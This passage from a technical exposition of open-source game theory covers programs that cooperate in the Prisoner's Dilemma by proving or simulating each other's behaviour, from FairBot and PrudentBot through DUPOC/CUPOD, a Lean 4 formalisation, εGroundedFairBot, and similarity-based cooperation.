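   and PA+1 proves "the other program defects against DefectBot": cooperate
else: defect
```

PA+1 is Peano Arithmetic with the added axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot passes PrudentBot's first test but fails the second because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

The second search needs the stronger system because of programs like FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires proving that PA doesn't prove the false statement "DefectBot cooperates". An inconsistent system proves everything, so this requires the consistency of PA, which PA can't prove but PA+1 takes as an axiom. If PrudentBot ran both searches in PA, it could no longer cooperate with itself.

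With the stronger system, FairBot passes the second test, and PA can prove that it does. The two programs' remaining conditions for cooperating depend on each other, as they do between two FairBots, and Löb's theorem again gives mutual cooperation. The same reasoning works for two PrudentBots. The table shows the payoff to the program on the left when it meets the program at the top.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
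|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Barasz and colleagues show that PrudentBot's code needs its reference to DefectBot, or something like it. They consider modal agents, which are programs whose actions depend only on what is provable about how the opponent treats them and how it treats certain simpler programs. If a modal agent considers only how the opponent treats it, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, then it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. Both opponents provably cooperate with such an agent, so it can't tell them apart.

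How modal agents act against each other depends only on the logical formulas that define them, and a finite procedure can compute their actions. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that does this and used it to check their theorems.

### No program is best against everyone

PrudentBot does at least as well as the other three programs in every column of the table, but no program is best against every opponent. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everything else, just as someone could write one that favours DefectBot over CliqueBot.

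Barasz and colleagues found that the problem persists among modal agents, which respond only to behaviour. It therefore doesn't depend on opponents that single out one text, which might seem unfair to count. If two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, then there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other. Their example is TrollBot, which cooperates with a program exactly when that program provably cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 3 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 1.

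Modal agents can fail to cooperate with opponents that are too hard to predict. Barasz and colleagues define a series of programs called WaitFairBot, numbered by $K$. The larger $K$ is, the more consistency axioms must be added to PA to prove that WaitFairBot cooperates. Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once $K$ is large enough. PrudentBot could run its searches in a stronger system, but it still couldn't prove that a WaitFairBot with a large enough $K$ cooperates.

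Whether a program can be exploited also depends on which opponents are possible. JustBot cooperates with X if X provably cooperates with *FairBot*. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because it behaves identically to FairBot and modal agents respond only to behaviour. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can easily exploit it.

Barasz and colleagues reply that nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot or a JustBot in practice, and that PrudentBot is good enough for the opponents that would arise naturally. This is reasonable, although they have no formal account of which opponents are natural. They also say that their programs don't solve bargaining problems. When a game has several efficient outcomes, the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn it into a coordination or bargaining game, and don't provide a way to resolve it.

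### A shorter route: Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem needs the self-referential sentence $\psi$, which has no obvious meaning for the programs in question. James Payor found a lemma that avoids it:

$$\text{if}\quad\vdash\Box(\Box x\to x)\to x,\quad\text{then}\quad\vdash x.$$

The proof is short enough to give in full:

1. $x\to(\Box x\to x)$. If $x$ is true, then it is true whether or not anyone can prove it.
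2. $\Box x\to\Box(\Box x\to x)$, by applying the first two rules for $\Box$ to line 1.
3. $\Box(\Box x\to x)\to x$, by assumption.
4. $\Box x\to x$, from lines 2 and 3.
5. $\Box(\Box x\to x)$, because line 4 is now proved.
6. $x$, from lines 5 and 3.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) interprets $x$ as "everyone in the group cooperates". A group is trustworthy in this sense if it cooperates whenever there is a proof that it will, written $\Box x\to x$. The lemma then means that a group will cooperate if its members cooperate whenever there is a proof that the group is trustworthy.

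Payor's lemma applies to a different program from FairBot, so it doesn't simplify the proof about FairBot itself. FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates. A program built for Payor's lemma looks for a proof that the group is trustworthy, which seems a weaker requirement at first. If it finds one, Löb's theorem guarantees a proof that everyone cooperates, so nobody can exploit the program if the proof system is sound. An earlier post, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, uses the lemma to make several programs cooperate at once and puts the saving in proof length at roughly a factor of three.

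### Proof searches that end

FairBot as defined so far can't run on a computer, because against DefectBot it would search forever for a proof that doesn't exist. Barasz and colleagues avoid this by treating their agents as formulas of arithmetic, where a true formula stands for cooperation and a false one for defection. They expected versions with limited search to behave the same way, given the right parameters. But Critch and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing results in logic cover every modal agent.

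Critch provided the missing theorem for FairBot. His version, FairBot$_k$, examines only proofs shorter than $k$ characters and defects if it finds none. He counts characters because a three-line proof isn't short if its first line is too long for any computer to store. Write $\Box_k\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ has a proof within budget $k$", and let $p(k)$ be a statement about the number $k$. The bounded form of Löb's theorem is

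$$\text{if}\;\;\vdash\forall k\,\big(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k)\to p(k)\big),\;\;\text{then}\;\;\vdash\forall k>\hat k\;\,p(k)\;\;\text{for some threshold }\hat k.$$

The function $f$ limits the length of the proofs and must grow fast enough with $k$. For FairBot$_k$ against itself, let $p(k)$ be "FairBot$_k$ cooperates with FairBot$_k$" and let $f(k)=k$. If a proof of $p(k)$ fits within the budget, FairBot$_k$ finds it and cooperates, so the condition holds, and both copies cooperate when $k$ is above the threshold.

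Two programs can cooperate this way even if their code and budgets differ. Critch calls a program G-fair if it can be proved that the program cooperates whenever there is a sufficiently short proof that its opponent cooperates. The longer the opponent's text, the longer that proof may be. Any two G-fair programs with large enough budgets cooperate, even if one is written in Python and the other in C++.

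### DUPOC and CUPOD

Critch and colleagues rename FairBot$_k$ as DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") and compare it with CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection").

```
DUPOC(k): if a proof of at most k characters shows that the other
          program cooperates with me: cooperate; else: defect

CUPOD(k): if a proof of at most k characters shows that the other
          program defects against me: defect; else: cooperate
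```

The budget matters even against the simplest opponents. CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot because ten characters aren't enough to prove anything about it. With a budget of a billion characters, CUPOD finds a proof that DefectBot defects, so it defects too.

For large budgets, two CUPODs defect against each other and two DUPOCs cooperate. Most people would expect the reverse, because CUPOD seems nicer: it cooperates by default and defects only on proof that its opponent defects too. If the proof system is sound, CUPOD therefore never exploits its opponent, and DUPOC is never exploited.

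Two CUPODs defect against each other, because the bounded version of Löb's theorem applies to CUPOD as well. If there is a short proof that both defect, each program finds it and defects, as the proof says they will. The theorem guarantees that such a proof exists. The usual mistake is to think that each program must prove that the other proves that the first proves, and so on, which no finite proof could contain. Both searches would then fail, and the programs would take their default actions. In fact, when either program meets a copy of itself, its search succeeds, so its default action doesn't matter.

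Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do when playing each other. After around five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% wrongly predicted defection.

Critch and colleagues think this may also apply to institutions. Two organisations might cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they then become transparent to each other, they could end up defecting like two CUPODs. They would do better to first adopt a DUPOC-like policy of cooperating once they know that the other side will. The paper includes a draft "cooperative affidavit", a signed statement with inspection records attached, which predicts that both institutions will cooperate. The affidavit doesn't enforce anything, so its prediction leads them to cooperate only if both really have such a policy. The analogy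 is loose, because inspectors who form an opinion about an organisation's culture haven't proved anything in the sense that Löb's theorem requires.

### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates when the two meet, but they couldn't prove it. Symmetry suggests the same answer but doesn't prove it either. The programs are nearly mirror images, so one might expect them to take opposite actions, and DUPOC can't be the one that cooperates because no program can exploit it. But CUPOD is DUPOC with the letters C and D exchanged only in its own code, not in the proof checker that both programs use. If the proof system treats the two actions differently, a statement and its mirror image might have shortest proofs of different lengths.

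Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved the problem by specifying a proof system in which the two actions are exactly symmetric. Their system adds two constants, $c_C$ and $c_D$, to the language of arithmetic, and one axiom to PA:

$$(c_C=0\wedge c_D=1)\;\vee\;(c_C=1\wedge c_D=0).$$

The axiom identifies the actions with the numbers 0 and 1 without specifying which is which. The system also includes the axiom with the constants exchanged. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

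Exchanging $c_C$ and $c_D$ throughout any proof gives a proof of the mirror-image statement with exactly the same length, because the axioms of PA don't contain the constants, the new axiom turns into its own mirror image, and the rules of logic still apply. (Duclaux and colleagues also had to design the names of programs inside these statements so that the names change in the right way.) Searches for proofs of a statement and of its mirror image therefore always succeed or fail together. If we exchange C and D in two programs, we exchange the actions that they take against each other.

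Suppose DUPOC plays $a$ against CUPOD and CUPOD plays $b$. Swapping C and D in both programs turns DUPOC into CUPOD and CUPOD into DUPOC, so the new CUPOD plays the opposite of $a$. But this is the same match with the players listed in the other order, so CUPOD still plays $b$. Therefore $b$ is the opposite of $a$, and one program cooperates while the other defects. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

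This holds for every budget, but the results for two DUPOCs and two CUPODs hold only for large ones. The following table gives the payoffs for large budgets.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **CUPOD** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem only for their own system, while Critch and colleagues had stated it for any system that meets certain efficiency conditions. In a system where the code for "cooperate" is 1 and the code for "defect" is 0, the exchange no longer turns proofs into proofs, so the argument doesn't apply. It would be odd if the result depended on how the actions are coded, but nobody has ruled that out.

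### A program that always defects

Duclaux and colleagues also found an error in the 2022 paper. It concerns DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues gave its match against CooperateBot as an easy exercise with mutual cooperation as the answer, which looks right because CooperateBot never defects.

In logic, however, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. A proof that DIMCID defects can therefore be extended, with a few more symbols, into a proof that *if* DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects. DIMCID defects when it finds a proof of that conditional, so a proof that it defects would lead it to defect. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists for every large enough budget. This argument doesn't depend on the opponent, so DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot,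 against which it gets 5.

The cooperative counterpart, CIMCIC, doesn't have this flaw. It cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". A proof that CIMCIC defects would also prove this conditional, but CIMCIC would then cooperate, making the first proof wrong, which can't happen in a sound system. Critch and colleagues showed that CIMCIC cooperates with copies of itself and with DUPOC.

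Three experts in the subject got an exercise marked "easy" wrong, which is a good argument for checking such results by machine. Duclaux and colleagues did this in Lean 4, a proof assistant whose central component, the kernel, verifies every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, and the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove. Because the kernel checks the proofs, a reader doesn't have to trust the language models, but does have to trust an existing library of mathematical logic and the ten definitions that determine what the theorems mean.

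The bounded form of Löb's theorem requires that if a statement has a proof of length $\ell$, the system can prove that such a proof exists without using vastly more than $\ell$ symbols. Critch and colleagues assumed that the length of this second proof grows in proportion to $\ell$. Duclaux and colleagues later proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16 in $\ell$, and showed that it is enough. Proving the bound takes 96,000 lines, more than half of the code.

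### Proving that a search has failed

The Lean code covers 12 programs, which form 78 pairings, counting each program against itself. Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcome of 69 of these. The other nine depend on an open question in logic about how hard it is to prove that a search has failed.

One might think that if a search with budget $k$ fails, a proof of that failure should fit within $k$ as well. A program called AntiBot shows that this isn't always so:

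```
if a proof of at most k symbols shows that I defect against myself: cooperate
else: defect
```

If AntiBot found the proof it was looking for, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. The search must therefore fail if the proof system is sound, so AntiBot defects against itself. A formal version of this proof must take more than $k$ symbols, because otherwise AntiBot would have found it.

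The same problem arises when DUPOC meets CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with every program except CUPOD. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, fails, and cooperates. DUPOC cooperates in return if it finds a proof within its budget that CupodTrollBot's equally long search fails. Otherwise, DUPOC defects even though CupodTrollBot cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues link all nine cases to the question of how many symbols a system needs to prove that none of its own proofs of length $n$ or less ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that it needs at least $n^{\varepsilon}$ symbols for some $\varepsilon>0$. No one knows whether about $n$ symbols are enough.

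This affects PrudentBot most. Barasz and colleagues could have it use the stronger system PA+1 to prove that a search fails, but a program with a limited proof-search budget can only be given a larger budget. Duclaux and colleagues built a version that uses the same budget for both searches. It cooperates with itself and with DUPOC if there are short proofs that a search fails. Otherwise, it defects against both and loses most of PrudentBot's appeal.

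The open question matters less for DUPOC. Critch and colleagues had suggested that DUPOCs could strongly affect a population because they reward any program whose cooperation they can verify. Duclaux and colleagues simulated this with eight programs, in populations where programs with above-average payoffs became more common. When they assumed that the short proofs of failure don't exist, all 1,000 random starting populations reached full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one. On the opposite assumption, 95.9% reached full cooperation. The results also depend on which programs are included. Adding CupodTrollBot and a similar program that defects only against DUPOC lowered the share from 100% to 97.5%.

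### Cost, shared logic and unreadable opponents

A practical objection is that proof search takes too long. Critch and colleagues define a search that goes through all possible texts in alphabetical order. With 100 available characters, there are $10^{2000}$ texts of length 1,000, too many for any computer to search.

Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search makes no difference to their theorems. If the first text each DUPOC tries is the right proof, both finish in a fraction of a second. This is a good answer when programmers expect their programs to meet, since they can supply the proof in advance. It helps less with strangers, because a program would have to find a new proof. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DUPOCs with a sensible search method could cooperate on an ordinary computer. The Lean work doesn't test this, because it establishes what the programs would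 do but doesn't run their searches.

No one knows how large the budget has to be, either. Duclaux and colleagues' proof shows that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. Levine lists this among his open problems for mathematicians and suggests starting with a weak proof system and recording the smallest budget at which two given programs cooperate.

Two FairBots can cooperate without sharing a proof system, whereas users of CliqueBot have to share a text. Barasz and colleagues show that the FairBots' systems can differ as long as both prove everything that some common system proves, Löb's theorem holds for the common system, and the common system can verify the overlap. The two systems can even contradict each other. A FairBot that uses PA+1 will cooperate with one that uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is *inconsistent*.

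However, the player with the false axiom can be exploited. An opponent that cooperates only if PA contains a contradiction always defects in practice, but the FairBot with the false axiom can prove that this opponent cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates and gets 0. Players need only share a common core of logic to cooperate, but each player's safety from exploitation depends on whether its own system is sound.

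The most serious limitation, in my view of the evidence so far, would be opponents about which nothing useful is provable.

Critch and colleagues mention "spaghetti code", programs so tangled that no bounded search can establish what they do. DUPOC defects against such a program even if the program would have cooperated. This gives programmers a reason to write code that others can analyse, which Critch and colleagues count as an advantage. That incentive doesn't help a player whose program is opaque for other reasons. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between their short programs and neural networks such as language models, whose behaviour nobody can currently derive from their parameters.

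Weaker claims about the opponent may be easier to prove. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least $q$, and then cooperates with probability $q$ itself. The probability that two such programs both cooperate is at least $2q-1$, or $q^2$ if their random choices are independent. For $q=0.9$, that is 0.8 or 0.81. Levine points to logical induction, which assigns something like probabilities to statements not yet proved or disproved. This could give a program a degree of confidence in its opponent before any proof is available. A program can also run its opponent instead of looking for a proof, provided that two programs running each other have some way to stop.

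## Cooperation by simulating the other program

A program can run its opponent's code to see whether the opponent cooperates or defects. This works even if the opponent is tangled code or a neural network that nobody could prove anything about. The obvious program then copies the opponent's action.

As Howard noted, two such programs never halt when they play each other, because each simulation has to wait for another simulation inside it to finish. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview by Filan (2026), Oesterheld points out that the copying program works if one player submits it first and the other reads it before choosing, because the second player's best reply is then to cooperate.

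### A coin toss that ends the chain

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) fixed the copying program by adding one line. He called the new program εGroundedFairBot, where ε (epsilon) is a small positive probability.

```
with probability ε: cooperate
otherwise: run the other program on my text and return its action
```

When two of these programs meet, each further simulation happens with probability $1-\epsilon$, so the probability of at least $n$ simulations is $(1-\epsilon)^n$. This falls to 0 as $n$ grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The expected number of simulations is

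$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}(1-\epsilon)^n=\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon},$$

or $1/\epsilon$ if we also count the original run. With ε = 0.1, that means nine simulations on average, and fewer than one chain in 200 goes past 50.

The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that ran it copies that move, and so on back to Row's program. Row therefore cooperates for certain, not just with probability ε. Column's program tosses its own coins and runs its own chain, probably of a different length, but every chain ends in cooperation. The two players can choose different values of ε, and one of them can choose 0, because the other player's coin is enough to end the chain.

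### When defecting pays

Whether this is an equilibrium depends on ε. The calculation below uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose Row submits εGroundedFairBot and Column submits DefectBot. Row cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies Column's defection, so Column gets

$$5\epsilon+1(1-\epsilon)=1+4\epsilon.$$

This is no more than the 3 from mutual cooperation if ε ≤ 1/2.

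But Column could also defect only some of the time. Column's program receives the same input in Row's simulation as in the real game, namely Row's text, so it defects with the same probability $d$ in both, though the random draws are separate. Row then defects with probability $r=(1-\epsilon)d$, and Column's expected payoff is

$$3(1-d)(1-r)+5d(1-r)+dr \;=\; 3+d\,\big[(3\epsilon-1)-(1-\epsilon)d\big].$$

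When $d$ is very small, the sign of the bracket depends on $3\epsilon-1$, so Column gains from a little defection whenever $\epsilon > 1/3$. If $\epsilon \le 1/3$, the bracket is negative for every positive $d$, and no deviation benefits Column. Since any program that halts has some value of $d$ against Row's program, this covers every program Column could submit.

When ε is between 1/3 and 1/2, a program earns less by always defecting than by always cooperating, but it can earn slightly more by defecting occasionally. With ε = 0.4, DefectBot gets 2.6, a program that always cooperates gets 3, and one that defects one time in six gets about 3.02. Defecting raises a program's payoff from 3 to 5 when the opponent cooperates, but only from 0 to 1 when the opponent defects, and the opponent cooperates much more often with a program that rarely defects.

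The second bound comes from these particular payoffs. Oesterheld's later work uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, so defecting gains exactly 1 whatever the other player does. Rare and constant defection then stop benefiting the defector at the same value, ε = 2/3.

A lower ε makes the program safer but slower. Unlike FairBot, εGroundedFairBot is slightly exploitable, since it gets $1-\epsilon$ against DefectBot instead of 1. Cutting ε to 0.01 makes that loss negligible but raises the average chain to 99 simulations. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, lists long run times among the program's weaknesses, and Filan objected that nearly all of the computation consists of two programs calling each other to no purpose. Oesterheld agreed and suggested a compiler that recognises when both programs have this form, draws the length of the chain at random and skips the calls. In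 the Prisoner's Dilemma, the compiler could also skip drawing a length, because every length leads to cooperation.

Like FairBot, the program also cooperates with CooperateBot. Oesterheld isn't sure that this is a fault when the opponent is a competent strategist. Such a player might randomise between CooperateBot, a second program that cooperates only with those that cooperate with CooperateBot, a third that cooperates only with those that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that exploits CooperateBot would then lose the second program's cooperation. In a tournament, however, he would expect most CooperateBots to be mistakes and would exploit them.

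Detecting them by simulation is awkward, though, because Row must test whether Column would still cooperate if Row defected. Column's program reads the text of Row's program, and it is unclear what text would count as "Row's program, except that it defects".

### Programs written by strangers

εGroundedFairBot responds only to what its opponent does, so extra spaces or a different programming language make no difference to it. A harder test is whether it can cooperate with a program built on another principle. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, checked this for five programs. The table translates his results into the payoffs used here. Each entry is the payoff to the program on the left against the program at the top.

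| | FairBot | CIMCIC | PrudentBot (adjusted) | εGroundedFairBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **CIMCIC** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot (adjusted)** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **εGroundedFairBot** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 − ε |
| **CliqueBot** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 4ε | 3 |

The easiest case is CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". εGroundedFairBot either cooperates outright or copies CIMCIC's move, so it cooperates whenever CIMCIC does. This is the statement CIMCIC needs to prove, and it follows directly from εGroundedFairBot's code.

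FairBot needs an unconditional proof that εGroundedFairBot will cooperate. Suppose such a proof exists. FairBot then finds it and cooperates, and εGroundedFairBot also cooperates, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move. So if εGroundedFairBot provably cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a proof of this conditional yields a proof that εGroundedFairBot cooperates. Oesterheld observes that playing against εGroundedFairBot is like playing against a copy of oneself, which is why programs designed to cooperate with their copies also cooperate with it.

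For the proofs, Oesterheld models the program's coin tosses as a random string of zeros and ones that the program receives as an extra input. If ε is $2^{-n}$, the program cooperates outright when the first $n$ digits are all 0. A proof then only has to treat two cases, strings that begin with $n$ zeros and strings that don't.

The original PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. It would therefore defect against εGroundedFairBot, which cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, and the two programs cooperate if θ ≤ 1 − ε. A PrudentBot with θ = 0.95 cooperates with εGroundedFairBot when ε = 0.05 but not when ε = 0.1. Two authors who have never spoken could easily choose incompatible values, though a PrudentBot author who knows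 that such opponents exist can choose a lower θ.

Apart from CliqueBot, any two of these programs form an equilibrium, with ε ≤ 1/3 for the payoffs used here. Players don't have to agree on a program text, or even on whether to prove or to simulate. This is a big improvement on CliqueBot, but the note mostly ignores limits on proof length, so the open question about PrudentBot with a fixed budget remains. The note also covers only the Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is no dispute over what cooperation means.

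### Simulations as earlier rounds

εGroundedFairBot closely resembles tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld generalised this to other strategies and other two-player games. His εGroundedπBot plays an opening move with probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent and applies a rule π to the action it observes. For εGroundedFairBot, the opening move is to cooperate and π is "do the same".

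The corresponding repeated game ends after each round with probability ε. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, the run that called it to the second, and so on up to the real action, which corresponds to the last round. Players in the repeated game don't know which round will be the last, just as a program can't detect whether it is running for real or inside a simulation.

The payoffs correspond too. A program's expected payoff is ε times the total payoff that its strategy would expect in the repeated game. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. There are $(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon$ later rounds on average, so

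$$\epsilon\left(5+\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}\right)=1+4\epsilon,$$

the same payoff that DefectBot had above. Programs inherit other properties in the same way, including how far an opponent can exploit them.

This lets programmers use strategies that game theorists have already studied. In a game with many degrees of cooperation, for example, π could be to cooperate slightly more than the opponent just did, so that a long chain approaches full cooperation. But π's only input is the opponent's last action, so it can't implement a grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection, or "win-stay, lose-shift", which also depends on the player's own last move. Both would require more than one simulation per run.

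### Why a third player is a problem

A third player also seems to require more than one simulation per run. Suppose each program simulates *both* of the others with probability $1-\epsilon$. Cooper and colleagues show that the first run starts $2(1-\epsilon)$ simulations on average, those start $4(1-\epsilon)^2$, and each later level multiplies the number by $2(1-\epsilon)$ again. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the tenth level has more than 350 simulations on average.

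This isn't merely slow, because the process may never end. Let $x$ be the probability that a run halts. It halts if the coin stops it at once or if both of its simulations halt, so

$$x=\epsilon+(1-\epsilon)x^2.$$

The equation for the halting probability has two solutions, 1 and $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, and the smaller one is correct. For ε below 1/2, that is $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, so with ε = 0.1 a run halts only one time in nine. Raising ε to 1/2 would make runs halt with probability 1, but the program would then cooperate unconditionally half the time.

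In some games each program can get by with simulating one other player, chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues' example is a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator gives 1 to everyone, including itself, and a defector keeps 2. If one player defects with probability $q$, the other two each defect with some probability $p$, because they may simulate the defector or each other:

$$p=\frac{1-\epsilon}{2}\,q+\frac{1-\epsilon}{2}\,p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{1-\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}\,q.$$

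The defector gains $q$ and loses $2p$, so defecting has no net benefit if ε ≤ 1/3 (coincidentally the same bound as before). The programs don't need to identify who defected first, since defecting punishes everyone.

The next example needs that information. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Player 1 can fine either of them 3 and give it to the other. Defecting instead of cooperating gains a player 5. The defector loses 3 if the other player also defects and another 3 if player 1 fines them, so deterring defection takes both punishments. But if player 1 simulates player 3 and sees a defection, player 3 may only be punishing player 2 for defecting. Player 1 would then wrongly fine player 3 and give the 3 to player 2.

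### A shared list of random numbers

Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by making all the simulations stop at the same point. Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and looks for the first one below ε. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.08. The third number is the first below 0.1, so two rounds came before. The program reconstructs them by running all the programs, itself included, on shortened lists. The list that starts at 0.08 gives each program's first move, and the list that starts at 0.35 gives each program's second move. The program then applies its rule π to this history.

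Every branch ends at 0.08, however many simulations there are. The expected running time is still infinite if at least two programs have an ε below 1/2 and the programs don't reuse results. But many of the simulations are duplicates. With $n$ players, each round has only $n$ different runs, so a program that stores their results finishes in an average time that grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

Because π can now depend on the whole history of any number of players, these programs can use grim triggers and fine the right defector. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem showing that the programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach with a joint lottery, as long as each player gets strictly more than their minmax value. In Chicken, this includes the fair coin toss worth −5 to each driver. The theorem leaves out only borderline cases, such as the agreement in the Prisoner's Dilemma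 that gave Row exactly 1.

This requires more coordination, because the match with a repeated game is exact only if everyone uses the same list, the same ε and the same way of counting rounds. Filan was uneasy about this, since the world has many public sources of randomness and strangers have no agreed way to choose one. Small mismatches do limited damage. If the programs use different values of ε, they still halt, no later than the first number below all of those values, but the theorem no longer predicts the payoffs.

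The players must also agree to punish anyone whose program reads *private* random numbers, because a simulation can't reproduce the real program's draws. No procedure can decide in general whether a program's action depends on such numbers, so Cooper and colleagues' programs only check whether the opponent's program reads them. Oesterheld conceded in the interview that this may be too strict. For example, a player choosing a password has a good reason to randomise privately, and under this rule the others could predict the password.

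### When each program tosses its own coins

Without a shared list, each program can draw its own and pass it to its simulations. The programs all still halt, but Row's simulated history differs from Column's, and neither matches what the players are about to do. For example, Row may have simulated a defection by a third player and be ready to punish it, while Column has simulated three rounds in which everyone cooperated.

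Cooper and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three pirates who have 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If any pirate defects, each defector takes 14 and the cooperators get nothing. If all three defect, only the first two get anything. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but one lawyer alone can't stop a defector.

Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, and does so in a way that makes its action the same in every round of any one simulated history. Each of the others then catches this with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 really does. They both hire lawyers 9 times in 16. Otherwise pirate 1 gets 14 or 10, depending on whether it really defects, and its average payoff is

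$$\tfrac{9}{16}\cdot 9+\tfrac{7}{16}\left(\tfrac34\cdot 14+\tfrac14\cdot 10\right)=10.75.$$

If the others punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 averages about 10.66. Either way, pirate 1 gets more than the 10 from cooperating, so mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium. With the shared list, both would see the same defection and hire their lawyers together.

Independent punishments are enough when their effects add up. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem without shared randomness for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The game with fines is one of these. A player who defects with probability $q$ gains $5q$ and loses $6q(1-\epsilon)$, so cooperation holds for $\epsilon$ below 1/6.

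Other programs can sometimes do better by taking more samples. In one of Cooper and colleagues' two-player examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in whose hands it doubles to $6. Player 2 then returns $4 or keeps everything. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money if the simulation is fair. If player 2 is greedy with probability $q$, a short calculation gives player 2 an average of $(1-q)(2+4q)$ dollars. That comes to $2.25 at $q=1/4$, more than the $2 from always being fair. If player 1 runs *two* independent simulations and sends only if both are fair, player 2's average is

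$$(1-q)^2(2+4q)=2-6q^2+4q^3,$$

which is below 2 for any positive $q$. Player 1 can afford two simulations because player 2 submits a program that is always fair and simulates nobody.

Taking more samples doesn't solve the pirates' problem. Cooper and colleagues consider all programs that use their opponents' code only by running it, and define a program's depth as the length of the longest chain of simulations it starts. The depth varies with the random draws, and a program can observe a defection at a given depth only if its own depth is greater. Let $t$ be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches at least three-quarters of the time, and suppose pirate 1 defects whenever it reaches $t$. To deter this, pirate 2's program must reach $t+1$ at least three-quarters of the time. But then pirate 2 can defect whenever it reaches $t+1$, and to deter that, pirate 1's program must reach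 $t+2$ at least three-quarters of the time, which contradicts the choice of $t$. So programs that only simulate, with no shared randomness, can't sustain every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's folk theorem, and nobody has yet determined exactly which outcomes they can sustain.

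## What changes when programs see each other only in part

In the models so far, every program receives its opponent's complete text, which is rare outside theory. A company may let outsiders query its software without showing them the code, and two traders may know only that the same firm built both their bots. Neural networks also have difficulty reading each other, because at least one must take in a network at least as large as itself, and most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. Programs with less information can still cooperate, but only if it is the right kind of information.

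### One noisy number

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, reduce the information to a single number that measures how different the two programs are. A trusted mediator might supply it, or the players might infer it from a shared code base. The simplest program that uses the number has a threshold $\theta$. It cooperates if the number is at most $\theta$ and otherwise defects. The difference between two such programs is the distance between their thresholds, and each program reads it with its own random error:

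$$d_i=|\theta_1-\theta_2|+Z_i .$$

Let each error $Z_i$ be uniform between 0 and 1. If Row's threshold is 1/2 and Column's is 3/4, the true difference is 1/4. Row cooperates if its error is at most 1/4, and Column cooperates if its error is at most 1/2, so they cooperate with probabilities 1/4 and 1/2.

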